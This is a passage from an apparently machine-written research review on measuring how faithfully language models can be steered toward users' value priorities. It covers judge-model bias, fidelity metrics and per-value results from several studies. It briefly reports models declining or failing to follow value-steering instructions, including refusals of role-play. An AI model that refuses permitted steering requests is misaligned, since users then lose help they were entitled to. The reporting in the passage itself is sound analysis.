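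Human ratings are an uncertain standard because people often disagree about which values a text expresses. To measure this disagreement, *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) collected 32,370 ratings from 1,079 people on 5,211 social media posts. For example, everyone who rated a post saying that not all disabilities are visible thought it strongly expressed concern for others, and nobody thought it expressed tradition. They were split on humility, because some took the post as a reminder not to judge by appearances. Agreement was low overall, and GPT-4o without further training agreed with people even less than they agreed with each other. A model trained on these ratings, then adapted to each person using a few of that person's own, predicted the person's ratings better than other people's ratings did. So some of the disagreement reflects stable differences in how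 people read, and averaging the ratings hides them.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh justify their rater partly with an earlier study that seems to show the opposite. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) used 4,503 posts from the same collection and compared a judge model with the average human rating. The judge's typical error was 1.45 points, while a single person's distance from the other raters was 1.74. The two results are compatible because one person's rating is noisy and this kind of error measure favors a judge that stays close to the middle. Such a judge can predict the average better than an individual does and still be poor at telling which posts express a value strongly. Staying close to the middle would distort scores most for responses that strongly express an unusual value.

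### When the judge shares the model's defaults

Random scoring errors mostly cancel out over many responses, but errors that affect some values more than others do not, and they could create or hide a steerability gap. Judge models are trained in much the same way as the models they score, so they may have the same trouble with advice that puts power or success first.

Suppose a response expresses power at 5, achievement at 4.5 and benevolence at 4, as a power-first user wanted. A judge that scores power 1.2 points too low records 3.8, which puts power last. The response then looks unfaithful although the model followed the instruction. If the judge scores benevolence accurately, scores for people who put benevolence first don't fall, so the gap looks wider than it is. This error would not affect steering gain, because subtracting the default score removes any constant bias. A judge used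 to considerate advice might instead score achievement too high in a mildly ambitious answer because the ambition stands out, which would make the gap look smaller.

Ranking responses against anchors helps if the judge makes the same error on both, because the error doesn't change their order. It helps less if the judge detects a desire to be in charge in a blunt sentence but misses it in polished career advice.

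Kim and colleagues chose Google's Gemma-3-27B as their judge because its judgements depended least on where a text appeared in the prompt. This does not show whether it favours some values. Gemma was also one of the ten models they tested, and it was among the most steerable. That result may well be real, but it would also appear if Gemma could interpret its own writing more easily than other models' writing. Kim and colleagues tried other judges and found only modest differences, but that comparison used unsteered responses.

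Replacing one judge with another is a weak test if both make the same mistakes. In Zhang, Xiao and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's similarity scores correlated more closely with those of a judge from the Chinese Qwen family (0.80) than with those of student raters (0.75). This could mean that the two models misread the same things, or just that models rate more consistently than students.

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of which values models misread. The researchers gave models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten Schwartz values, and asked which value each text mainly expressed. The 20 models in the main analysis were right 68 per cent of the time. They recognised benevolence in 82 per cent of its texts but universalism in only 48 per cent. They mistook 30 per cent of the universalism texts for benevolence,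 but only 3 per cent of the benevolence texts for universalism. Typically, they interpreted a demand for fairness to everyone as a story about kindness to a particular person. They also tended to read tradition as conformity, and security as power.

The models missed universalism most often, even though it is close to the top of the default profiles measured so far, so they don't simply fail to recognise the values they rank low. Achievement and power together made up the right share of the models' labels to within 0.14 percentage points, but an accurate total can hide errors that cancel. Reading security as power raises the total, and reading achievement as self-direction, another recurring mistake, lowers it. The models also differed greatly. Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate, was right 86 per cent of the time, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80 per cent of the universalism texts as benevolence.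 A judge that made this mistake would score advice written for someone who puts universalism first as unfaithful, however good the advice was.

The test probably understates the problem, because it includes only texts whose value two other models had agreed on. At least one of two human readers then chose that value for 95 per cent of the texts, and both did for 61 per cent. The texts are also short, each has one official answer, and none is advice from a steered model.

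A good check of the judge would have people rate steered responses for both common and rare profiles, with enough ratings to examine each value separately. It would report how far the judge's scores are above or below people's for each value, because a correlation wouldn't show if the judge scored every mention of power a point too low. Some raters should hold the rare priority themselves, because those who don't might miss the same things as the judge.

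None of these studies has published such a check. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues calculated the correlation between judge and students for each value but report only the average over all ten. Poole and Jahanbakhsh have ratings of the right kind of text, but too few. Their participants rated 255 steered responses with at most two targeted values in each, or about 27 ratings per value if spread evenly. Finding an error of a few tenths of a point in one value would probably take several times as many.

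## How is the gap between requested and delivered values calculated?

After a judge model scores the values in a response, researchers compare those scores with the profile the user asked for. Depending on the calculation they use, the same responses can make rare priorities look the hardest to reach or the easiest.

Suppose a user, Clara, wants advice that puts power first, followed by achievement, security and benevolence. The unsteered model ranks these four values in the reverse order. This default is realistic. *STONIC* (2026) profiled models' values in four ways. Two produced the same order as Clara's model, and the other two each differed only by swapping one pair of adjacent values.

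A weak steering method moves achievement above security but leaves benevolence first and power last. A strong method delivers achievement, power, security and benevolence, in that order, so only the top two are swapped. The table also gives invented scores on a judge's scale from 1 to 6.

| Value | Requested | Default | Weak method | Strong method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
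| Achievement | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Security | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Benevolence | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

### How far did the model move?

Steering gain is the steered score minus the default score. A larger gain isn't always better, because it can overshoot the request. Clara's request implies a rise of 3 points in power and 1 point in achievement. The weak method doesn't raise power at all, but it raises achievement by exactly 1 point. The strong method raises both by 2 points, which is closer to the request for power but too much for achievement.

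Researchers who steer models through their activations often measure gain as a slope. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) pairs each prompt with two possible completions, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't. The model's propensity is the difference between its logits for the two completions, where a logit is the raw score a model gives a continuation before converting scores into probabilities. The researchers add the steering direction at several strengths, then fit a straight line to the average propensity at each strength. A steep line means the model responds strongly to steering, whatever it preferred at the start.

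An average can hide prompts on which steering backfires. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) therefore also measures the share of prompts on which steering lowers the propensity. Suppose a method raises power by 2 points in three-quarters of responses and lowers it by 2 in the rest. The average gain is 1 point, but a quarter of the responses are further from Clara's request than they would be without steering.

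Neither calculation includes a target, so a model could have a steep slope and still never produce the profile that Clara wants.

### How close did it come to the request?

Wu and Bodhwani propose a test that does include the target. It subtracts the distance after steering from the distance before:

$$\Delta = D(\text{default}, \text{target}) - D(\text{steered}, \text{target})$$

where D is any suitable measure of distance. A positive result means that steering brought the model closer to the target, and a negative one means that it moved the model away. They wrote the formula for groups whose answers a survey has recorded, and they note that a request for a value needs its own kind of evidence. For Clara, that could be her answers to a values questionnaire.

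The test rules out movement in the wrong direction, but it is easy to pass. Clara's weak method passes even though its advice still puts benevolence first and power last. Researchers therefore need to choose a measure of distance and report the remaining distance as well as the improvement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use three measures of agreement or distance, each of which leaves something out.

**Spearman rank correlation** compares two orders. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones, and random orders average 0. When no values tie, the formula is

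$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d<sub>i</sub> is the difference between a value's requested and delivered ranks, and n is the number of values. Under the weak method, power and benevolence are each three places off, so the squared differences add up to 18 and the correlation is −0.8. Under the strong method, two values are one place off, the sum is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. Poole and Jahanbakhsh give tied values their average rank, and they include only the values that bear on the scenario, so that a response about a job doesn't lose points for ignoring nature.

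Rank correlation treats the top and bottom of the list alike. A response that ranked power, achievement, benevolence, security would also score 0.8, though Clara would probably prefer it to the strong method's response because it puts power first. The measure also ignores how far apart the scores are. A response with scores of 3.8, 3.6, 3.4 and 3.2 would get a perfect 1 even though it gives all four values almost the same weight.

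**Jensen–Shannon divergence** compares proportions instead of ranks. The simplest way to get proportions is to divide each score by the total, so that Clara's request gives power 5/14 of the emphasis. If P is the requested set of proportions, Q the delivered set, and M the average of the two, the divergence is

$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

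The divergence is 0 when the proportions match and higher when they don't. The strong method scores 0.006, while the almost flat response scores a worse 0.013, even though its order is perfect. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's main experiment, the best method raised the average rank correlation from 0.13 to 0.52 but reduced the divergence only from 0.176 to 0.126. Much of the mismatch in emphasis therefore probably remained.

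The divergence uses only proportions, so it doesn't measure how strongly a response expresses the values. A response that scored 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 would match Clara's request perfectly while barely expressing any of them. Wu and Bodhwani also warn that figures from two studies may not be comparable, because some researchers report the square root of the divergence or use a different logarithm base.

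**Top-k overlap** compares the k highest values in the request, which matter most to the user, with the k highest in the response. It is the number of values on both lists divided by the number of distinct values across the two lists. For k = 2, Clara's list is power and achievement, and the weak method's list is benevolence and achievement. They share one of three distinct values, so the overlap is 0.33. Poole and Jahanbakhsh keep all values that tie for last place on a list.

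This measure ignores order within the list and everything below it. With k = 2, the strong method gets a perfect 1, but with k = 1 it gets 0, because it put achievement first. A large k also inflates the score of a poor response when there are only a few values to choose from. Two lists of three values drawn from the same four must share at least two, so even Clara's default response, which is as wrong as possible, has a top-3 overlap of 0.5. A similar effect may explain why Poole and Jahanbakhsh's unsteered model scored 0.53 on top-3 overlap but only 0.22 on top-1.

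| Measure | Default | Weak method | Strong method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | −1 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gain in rank correlation | | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.076 | 0.068 | 0.006 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

### What happens as the steering gets stronger?

A single measurement also depends on how hard someone tried to steer the model. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) measured how behaviour changes with this effort. They used lists of statements that express a trait or its opposite, such as "I tend to enjoy getting into confrontations" for low agreeableness. The prompt tells the model to abide by k of these statements, and k is the steering effort. The model then answers yes or no to whether it would say other statements about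 the same trait.

From the answers, the researchers estimate a distribution for how likely the model is to show the trait. They do this without steering, with steering, and for two imaginary extremes in which every answer points the same way. The index for steering toward the trait is

$$\gamma^{+}_{k} = \frac{W(p, \hat{p}^{+}) - W(p_{k}^{+}, \hat{p}^{+})}{W(\hat{p}^{+}, \hat{p}^{-})}$$

where p is the default distribution, p<sub>k</sub><sup>+</sup> is the distribution after steering with k statements, and the two distributions with hats are the extremes. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to shift, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The numerator has the same form as Wu and Bodhwani's test, with the extreme as the target. A negative index means that the model moved away from the trait it was asked to show.

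Plotting the index against k gives a steerability curve. More statements generally moved the six models further, though not always, and the more advanced models levelled off sooner. A gap for a rare value measured with one short instruction might therefore shrink with a longer one, and a value that takes five sentences of prompting to reach is a smaller problem than one that no prompt can reach.

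With a single statement, the index for Llama-3-8B averaged 0.22 toward the traits and 0.56 away from them. Miehling and colleagues conclude that models are harder to steer in some directions than others. However, some of the difference could come from where the models started. The index divides by the full distance between the two extremes, rather than by the distance from the default to one extreme, which they call the steering capacity. If a model already shows a trait in 90 per cent of its answers, steering it to 100 per cent scores about 0.1, the highest possible score in that direction. Steering it down to 45 per cent scores about 0.45, although that covers only half the distance to zero.

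The index also can't represent a moderate request, because its target is always an extreme. Since each statement concerns only one trait, the index can't show what happens to the others. Clara's request requires higher power and lower benevolence, but a method that raised both would look successful if only power were measured.

### Giving rare requests equal weight

Many tests draw on real conversations or text from the internet, where common requests dominate. For example, people often ask for a text to be more formal and longer, but seldom for it to be more formal and shorter. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) considers several attributes at once and samples goals evenly across the whole range, so both requests count equally.

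The mix of requests in a test can greatly change the average score. Suppose a user, David, wants the values in the model's default order, so his rank correlation is 1 without any steering. If 95 per cent of the requests resemble David's and 5 per cent resemble Clara's, the weak method averages 0.91, which looks excellent. If both kinds of request are weighted equally, it averages 0.1.

There are usually far too many combinations of values to test them all, so sampling evenly still leaves most untested. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses six moral attributes with seven levels each, which gives 117,649 possible targets. For methods that need a new prompt for every target, it draws ten targets at random for each number of attributes, from one to six. Some of these targets may not describe any real person. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's profiles avoid that problem because they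 come from real people. But the researchers picked the most dissimilar people for each leading value, so the averages don't estimate what a typical person would receive.

Chang and colleagues tested text rewriting, not values. They chose four attributes that formulas can calculate without a judge model: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each is a dimension running from 0 to 1, so the original text, the requested text and the delivered text are all points in the same space. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the requested and delivered points. They split it into two parts:

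$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\text{error along the requested direction}}{\text{length of the requested change}}$$

$$\text{side effects} = \frac{\text{error at right angles to the requested direction}}{\text{length of the actual change}}$$

The same formulas apply to Clara, who wants changes of +3 in power, +1 in achievement, −1 in security and −3 in benevolence. The strong method has side effects of 0.32 and covers 90 per cent of the distance in that direction, so its miscalibration is 0.1. The weak method has side effects of 0.95 and covers only 10 per cent, so its miscalibration is 0.9.

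That last figure is odd because the weak method made no unwanted changes. It moved achievement and security as Clara wanted and left the other two values alone. The formula still counts this as a side effect because the four changes are out of proportion to her request. "Side effects" here include requested changes that the model made unevenly, as well as changes that nobody requested.

The main test had 2,048 requests, each for changes to three of the four attributes. The best Llama model, Llama-3.3-70B, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. Larger models were better at changing a text by the right amount. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Side effects decreased much less, and even Llama-3.3-70B had a median of 0.718. The models all date from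 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Some of these side effects must come from uneven execution, but a simpler analysis also found real unwanted changes. When Chang and colleagues asked for harder reading without mentioning formality, the model generally made the text more formal as well. Harder texts are often more formal, but the formulas for the two attributes don't require it. The median error was 0.404 for requests that followed this pattern and 0.535 for requests that went against it, such as those for harder but less formal text.

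They then tried three remedies:

- **Better prompts** reduced miscalibration, in one case from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects stayed high.
- **Repeated attempts** worked better. The best of four rewrites by the small Llama-3.1-8B had a lower median error (0.404) than a single rewrite by GPT-4.1 (0.429). So the small model can produce good rewrites, but rarely does. Each further doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031, and picking the best attempt requires a way to measure the error.
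- **Reinforcement learning**, which rewarded the small model for rewrites with a low steering error, reduced the mean error from 0.300 to 0.119 in a test with only two attributes. That beat the best of 128 attempts by the untrained model (0.210). Side effects didn't improve, going from 0.147 to 0.160.

The untrained model's low side effects in this smaller test are misleading, because in 13 per cent of cases it copied the original text and so changed nothing. When the researchers rewarded low side effects alone, miscalibration rose from 0.986 to 1.463. Any score that penalises only unwanted changes would favour a model that ignored Clara's request.

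The formulas measure the attributes exactly, so these errors come from the models and not from a judge. Nobody can measure values that exactly. The figures don't apply to values, but the reasons for sampling requests evenly and for separating the two kinds of error still do.

### The steerability gap and the ceiling

The steerability gap in this example is David's fidelity minus Clara's, with "rare" meaning low in the default profile. If we assume that neither method changes the responses David receives, the gap in rank correlation is:

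| | David | Clara | Steerability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Weak method | 1 | −0.8 | 1.8 |
| Strong method | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The gap alone can mislead, because it also shrinks when a model serves common requests less well. This happened in Chang and colleagues' experiment. Before reinforcement learning, side effects averaged 0.216 for requests that followed the usual pattern and 0.330 for those that went against it. Afterwards, they averaged 0.322 and 0.317. The difference nearly disappeared, almost entirely because side effects increased for the usual requests. Researchers should therefore publish both fidelities alongside the gap.

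Comparing gains is even worse. Under the strong method, Clara's gain is 1.8 and David's is 0, but David already had what he wanted, so his score started at the maximum. The difference in gains therefore doesn't show that rare priorities are much easier to steer toward.

Ceilings also distort comparisons between people who do have room to improve. A third user, Ewa, wants security first, then benevolence, achievement and power. The default order is only one swap away, so she starts at 0.8. If steering gives her exactly what she asked for, she gains 0.2. Clara gains the same amount under the weak method, even though her advice still puts power last.

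Dividing each gain by the room available, or headroom, corrects for this:

$$\text{headroom-adjusted gain} = \frac{\text{steered} - \text{default}}{1 - \text{default}}$$

Ewa's adjusted gain is 1. Clara's is 0.1 under the weak method and 0.9 under the strong one. Richard Hake introduced the formula in 1998 to compare physics classes that started with different test scores. *Normalized gain* (McKagan, Sayre and Madsen, 2016) describes it as the amount students learned divided by the amount they could have learned. Its use for value profiles here is only an illustration, not an established measure of steering.

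Adjusting for headroom can reverse which group gains more. With Poole and Jahanbakhsh's strongest method on Llama, people who put dominance first gained 0.45 from a start of −0.04, while people who put tradition first gained 0.40 from a start of 0.19. As a share of headroom, the dominance group gained 0.43 and the tradition group 0.49.

The formula is undefined for David because it would divide zero by zero. It also exaggerates losses for people who start near the maximum score. If steering lowered Ewa's score from 0.8 to 0.4, her adjusted gain would be −2, whereas Clara's can't fall below 0.

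The result also depends on whether the gain is calculated before or after averaging. McKagan and colleagues note that some teachers calculate the gain from class averages and others average the students' individual gains, often without saying which they did. For Clara under the weak method and Ewa after perfect steering, averaging the individual gains gives 0.55, but calculating one gain from their average scores gives 0.18.

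Finally, a score of 1 may be impossible to achieve. The judge model's errors would lower the measured correlation even if a response followed the profile perfectly. The question can also limit the score. For example, advice about a sick father has to discuss his care, however low the user ranks benevolence. If the highest achievable score is lower for some profiles than for others, the adjusted gain will be too low for those profiles. Researchers could estimate this maximum by having people with each profile write their own responses and scoring those the same way.

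### What a sound report contains

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size. In one, 80 per cent of people prefer option A, and in the other 20 per cent do. A model that swaps the two groups gets both badly wrong, yet it matches the overall figure of 50 per cent. Steering results should therefore include the requested and delivered scores for every value, and separate results for each kind of profile. In Clara's case, these scores would show that the strong method leaves power 1 point too low and achievement 1 point too high, which a correlation of 0.8 doesn't show.

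Wu and Bodhwani want improvements to hold up when the request is reasonably reworded. In Chang and colleagues' test, different prompts for the same goals changed one model's median miscalibration by a third. If a test uses a single wording, a low score for a value such as power might only mean that the model responds badly to that sentence. It would help to test every value with several wordings and report how much the scores vary between them.

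The number of responses can make the results look more precise than they are. For each method, Poole and Jahanbakhsh scored 20,064 responses, or 1,056 for each leading value, but those 1,056 come from only eight people, each paired with the same 132 scenarios. Eight people who put dominance first may not resemble others who do, and adding scenarios wouldn't fix that. The study's statistical tests of the methods allow for differences between people and between scenarios. Figures for single values should also allow for these differences, with a margin of error that reflects the number of people.

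Chang and colleagues removed refusals and failed rewrites before calculating their scores. Such exclusions can make a model look better than it is, but they hardly mattered for the main results, where the researchers removed at most six responses from any test. Two other models, o1-mini and o3-mini, refused or broke off so often that the researchers reported them separately.

Models probably refuse requests for some values more often than others, and may well decline more requests about power than about benevolence. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 requests like Clara's and averages 0.8 on the rest. Reporting only the 0.8 hides the refusals. Scoring each refusal as −1 lowers the average to 0.44, but that mixes poor advice with no advice, and the developer may have intended some of the refusals. Researchers should instead report both the refusal rate and the fidelity of the other responses.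 They should also state how they classify a response that gives the advice but adds a warning, because counting it as a refusal could raise the average for the rest.

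## How much harder are rare priorities to reach than common ones?

With the best steering method in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's test, a small Llama model's advice had an average rank correlation of 0.57 with the priorities of people who put universalism or benevolence first. The correlation was 0.44 for people who put achievement or power first, values that are "rare" in the sense that they rank low in the model's default profile. Steering helped the second group slightly more than the first, narrowing the steerability gap between them from 0.20 to 0.13.

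Other researchers have measured how easily models express a single value more or less strongly, choose between two competing values, or pick the response that suits a given user. Their results are also uneven, but some don't fit the idea that rare values are harder to reach.

### The test with 152 profiles

The 152 profiles, eight for each top value, came from a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans who completed the 57-item questionnaire. Poole and Jahanbakhsh deliberately included both peaked profiles, in which a few values are far above the rest, and flat ones, in which all 19 are close together.

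OpenAI models wrote 1,501 scenarios in which someone asks for advice while torn between two values, like the person with the residency and the neighbours' medication. The two values came from different higher-order groups, which gave 132 pairs with up to 12 scenarios each. Three models checked the scenarios, and the researchers kept those in which both sides were defensible and the wording favoured neither. The final test used one scenario per pair, none of which had been used to train or tune the steering methods.

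Such conflicts also occur in real use. In 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, a classifier found 92 requests for personal advice. In 23 of these, or a quarter, two central values from different groups conflicted. With so few requests, the true share could be anywhere from 17 to 35 per cent.

Few of a person's values are relevant to any one question, so the system chose which to steer toward. A model rated each value as central to the scenario (1), partly relevant (0.5) or irrelevant (0), and the system multiplied that rating by the person's centred score for the value. Suppose someone scores +1.2 on achievement, +0.8 on self-direction and −0.5 on caring. If achievement is partly relevant and the other two are central, the products are 0.6, 0.8 and −0.5. The system then steers toward self-direction and achievement, and the prompt lists caring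 as a lower priority.

The table gives the average rank correlation between the person's values and those in the response. A "targeted prompt" names only the values chosen in this way.

| What the model received | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.131 | 0.096 | 0.064 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.067 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 0.399 | 0.214 |
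| Activation steering alone | 0.336 | 0.343 | |
| Adapters alone | 0.377 | 0.249 | |
| Targeted prompt | 0.372 | 0.541 | 0.354 |
| Targeted prompt and activation steering | 0.478 | 0.543 | |
| Targeted prompt and adapters | 0.522 | 0.593 | |

Demographic details made almost no difference. The targeted prompt did better than the full profile on all three models, although it contained less information. On Llama the advantage was 0.08 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.09). Even with the best method, the average overlap on Llama between the person's highest value and the response's highest value was only 0.41 out of 1.

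### Where the gap comes from

The next table breaks these averages down by the person's top value. "Best" means the targeted prompt with adapters for Llama and Qwen, and the targeted prompt alone for Gemini.

| Top value | Llama, unsteered | Llama, best | Llama, gain | Qwen, best | Gemini, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power: dominance | −0.04 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Security: personal | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
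| Achievement | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Face | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Self-direction: action | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Power: resources | −0.04 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Hedonism | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Self-direction: thought | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Humility | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Universalism: concern | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
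| Benevolence: dependability | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Security: societal | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Benevolence: caring | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Conformity: rules | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Stimulation | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Universalism: tolerance | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
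| Tradition | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Universalism: nature | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.37 |

On Llama, people who put dominance first ended lowest and people who put the preservation of nature first ended highest. But the dominance group gained more from steering, 0.45 compared with 0.37. Steering narrowed the gap between the two groups from 0.28 to 0.20, so the remaining gap comes from where the model started. If the model had ignored requests for dominance, that group would have gained little.

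Equal gains therefore leave the gap in place, and the steered advice keeps the default's bias. To serve both groups equally well, a method would have to move the model much further for people who put dominance first than for people who put nature first. The dominance group instead gained slightly less as a share of the distance to a perfect score (43 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for the nature group).

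The results for emphasis are less encouraging. Even with the best available steering, the balance of values in the model's advice fitted the dominance group worse than its unsteered advice fitted people who put nature first. Steering reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence for the dominance group from 0.229 to 0.163 (lower is better), but the nature group's divergence was 0.155 without steering.

The gap also depends on the method. When Llama received the full profile in its prompt, the dominance group's score rose only to 0.04 while the nature group's rose to 0.42, which widened the gap between them to 0.38. The dominance group also came last with this method on Qwen (0.17) and Gemini (0.07). Someone with these priorities who pastes a full value profile into a chatbot might see little benefit.

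Starting points only partly explain where groups end up. On Llama, the people who put achievement first and those who put stimulation first both started at 0.11, but the achievement group ended at 0.43 and the stimulation group at 0.57. The achievement group also had the smallest gain of all 19 groups on both Qwen and Gemini, and on Qwen it ended lowest. The models seem harder to steer toward achievement in particular, but the same eight people represent achievement on all three models, so the cause could be something else in their profiles.

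Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the pattern reflects the models' prosocial and cautious defaults. The results fit the prosocial explanation better than the cautious one. Personal security is a cautious value, yet the people who put it first ended second lowest on Llama, while people who put society's security first did well. The results seem to depend more on whether a value concerns oneself or others. On average, the nine values that Schwartz's theory classes as personally focused (self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, face and personal security, with their subdivisions) rose from 0.07 to 0.48 on Llama. The ten socially focused values rose from 0.19 to 0.57.

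The gap also appears in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a larger commercial model, so it isn't confined to small open ones. Gemini received only prompts, so the OpenAI-written texts used to train the adapters can't have inflated its scores. With the targeted prompt, the personally focused groups averaged 0.330 and the socially focused ones 0.375. This gap of about 0.04 is half the size of Llama's and about the same as Gemini's own gap before steering. The dominance group again scored lowest, but people who put hedonism first tied for the highest score.

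### Raising or lowering one value at a time

Steering toward a whole profile changes many values at once, so it is hard to tell which ones were difficult to shift. Kim and colleagues steered ten models toward or away from one value at a time. They used 32 values: 12 from Schwartz's theory, six moral foundations such as fairness and loyalty, seven duties and seven kinds of rights. For each value, a model answered 500 questions as a person who strongly values it, slightly values it, slightly rejects it or strongly rejects it. They then calculated the steering gain on their scale from −10 to 10.

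The models fell into three groups. Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were weakly steerable, and their scores for benevolence and universalism stayed close to the default even when the prompt told them to strongly reject these values. Qwen3-32B, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-20b and Mistral Small 3.1 were moderately steerable. Grok-4, Gemma-3-27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4-32B moved furthest in both directions. All ten date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

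Weak steerability can have different causes. One prompt asked the models to play someone who strongly rejects the well-being of people close to them, and to decide whether to give up a luxury to donate to charity. Gemini kept the luxury and dismissed the needs of others. Claude declined to play the role, while Phi-4 suggested splitting the money. Claude's answer could reflect a limit its developer intended, but Phi-4's looks more like a failure to follow the instruction.

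A second version of the test gave the model short texts that the user had supposedly written or agreed with, and the model had to infer the value from them. The three groups of models stayed the same, but the largest shifts were smaller. This version is probably closer to ordinary use, since people rarely announce that they "strongly reject" something.

Three patterns appeared across the values:

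- **Conformity barely moved in either direction.** In a smaller test on other questions, it averaged 7.1 when the prompt asked for it and still 4.7 when the prompt asked the models to reject it. Benevolence went from 6.5 to −3.3.
- **Hedonism rose easily but resisted lowering,** as did most of the rights. Other models rank hedonism at or near the bottom by default, so there may have been little of it to remove. The scale does leave room below that for advice that actively opposes pleasure.
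- **Many values moved both ways, depending on the room available.** Security started high, so it could fall a long way but hardly rise.

When the researchers asked models to reject the two parts of conformity, following rules and avoiding upsetting others, the score fell to −1.7. The models could therefore write advice that went against conformity, and the obstacle was probably the wording of the direct request. A test that used only the direct request would have wrongly suggested that they couldn't.

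To match someone who puts power first, a model must give more weight to power and less to benevolence. If it only raises power, it still gets the order wrong. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found some evidence that lowering other values matters too. When they removed the list of lower priorities from the targeted prompt, the average rank correlation on Llama fell from 0.363 to 0.295. This average covers all users, so it doesn't show that people who put power first lost the most.

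Lowering a favoured value may also have a shorter-lived effect than raising it. Kim and colleagues told Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B at the start of a conversation to strongly value or strongly reject benevolence, then asked 100 questions without repeating the instruction. Both effects drifted toward neutral, with the rejection fading slightly faster. The tests described so far score single replies, so they could understate the gap in a long conversation.

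### When two values compete

Advice usually involves a choice between values, and a model may follow one value easily until it conflicts with another. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) contains 345 high-stakes dilemmas collected from websites on medicine, business, journalism and government. In one, a psychiatrist considers training to provide hormone therapy. This would improve transgender patients' access to care, but they might then stop confiding in him for fear he would delay treatment.

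For each dilemma, the researchers described two characters who care about both values, one who puts the first value ahead and one who puts the second ahead. They asked ten models whether each character would find the action acceptable. They also asked about the action without describing a character, to find each model's own preference.

The model's answers place it on a scale from 0, where it always sides with one value, to 1, where it always sides with the other. Steerability is the share of the distance from its starting position to the end it is steered toward that the model covers. Suppose a model starts at 0.3 on a scale from safety to self-esteem. If a safety-minded character moves it to 0.06, it has covered 0.24 of the available 0.3, so its steerability toward safety is 0.8. If a character who puts self-esteem first moves it to 0.72, it has covered 0.42 of the available 0.7, so its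 steerability toward self-esteem is 0.6.

The more a model preferred one value, the less steerable it tended to be toward the other. The correlation was statistically significant but weak (−0.243), accounting for only about 6 per cent of the variation in ranks. It was much stronger for the Qwen (−0.629) and Llama (−0.547) models. The Mistral, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 families showed no significant relationship.

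This result goes beyond the comparison of starting points because the measure already accounts for how far a model has to move. On Qwen and Llama models, a strong default seems to make that distance harder to cover as well as longer. The calculation may exaggerate this effect, because a model that starts near one end has little distance left in that direction, so one or two changed answers can produce a high score there.

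Lee and colleagues also compared a smaller model with a larger one in each family. The smaller models had larger differences between the two directions, and the larger ones were more steerable overall. The per-value results for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B may therefore overstate the gap in the much larger models that most people use. Gemini's smaller gap would fit this pattern, but Gemini also had lower fidelity overall, so size can't be the whole explanation.

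The framing of the question also changed the asymmetry. Models generally followed a character's values better when asked about the character than when the prompt put them in the character's place. Steering toward safety and away from self-esteem was an exception, working better when the model was in the character's place. Lee and colleagues suggest that training had probably emphasised safety, so the model's own preference helped.

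### Can a reward model recognise the right answer?

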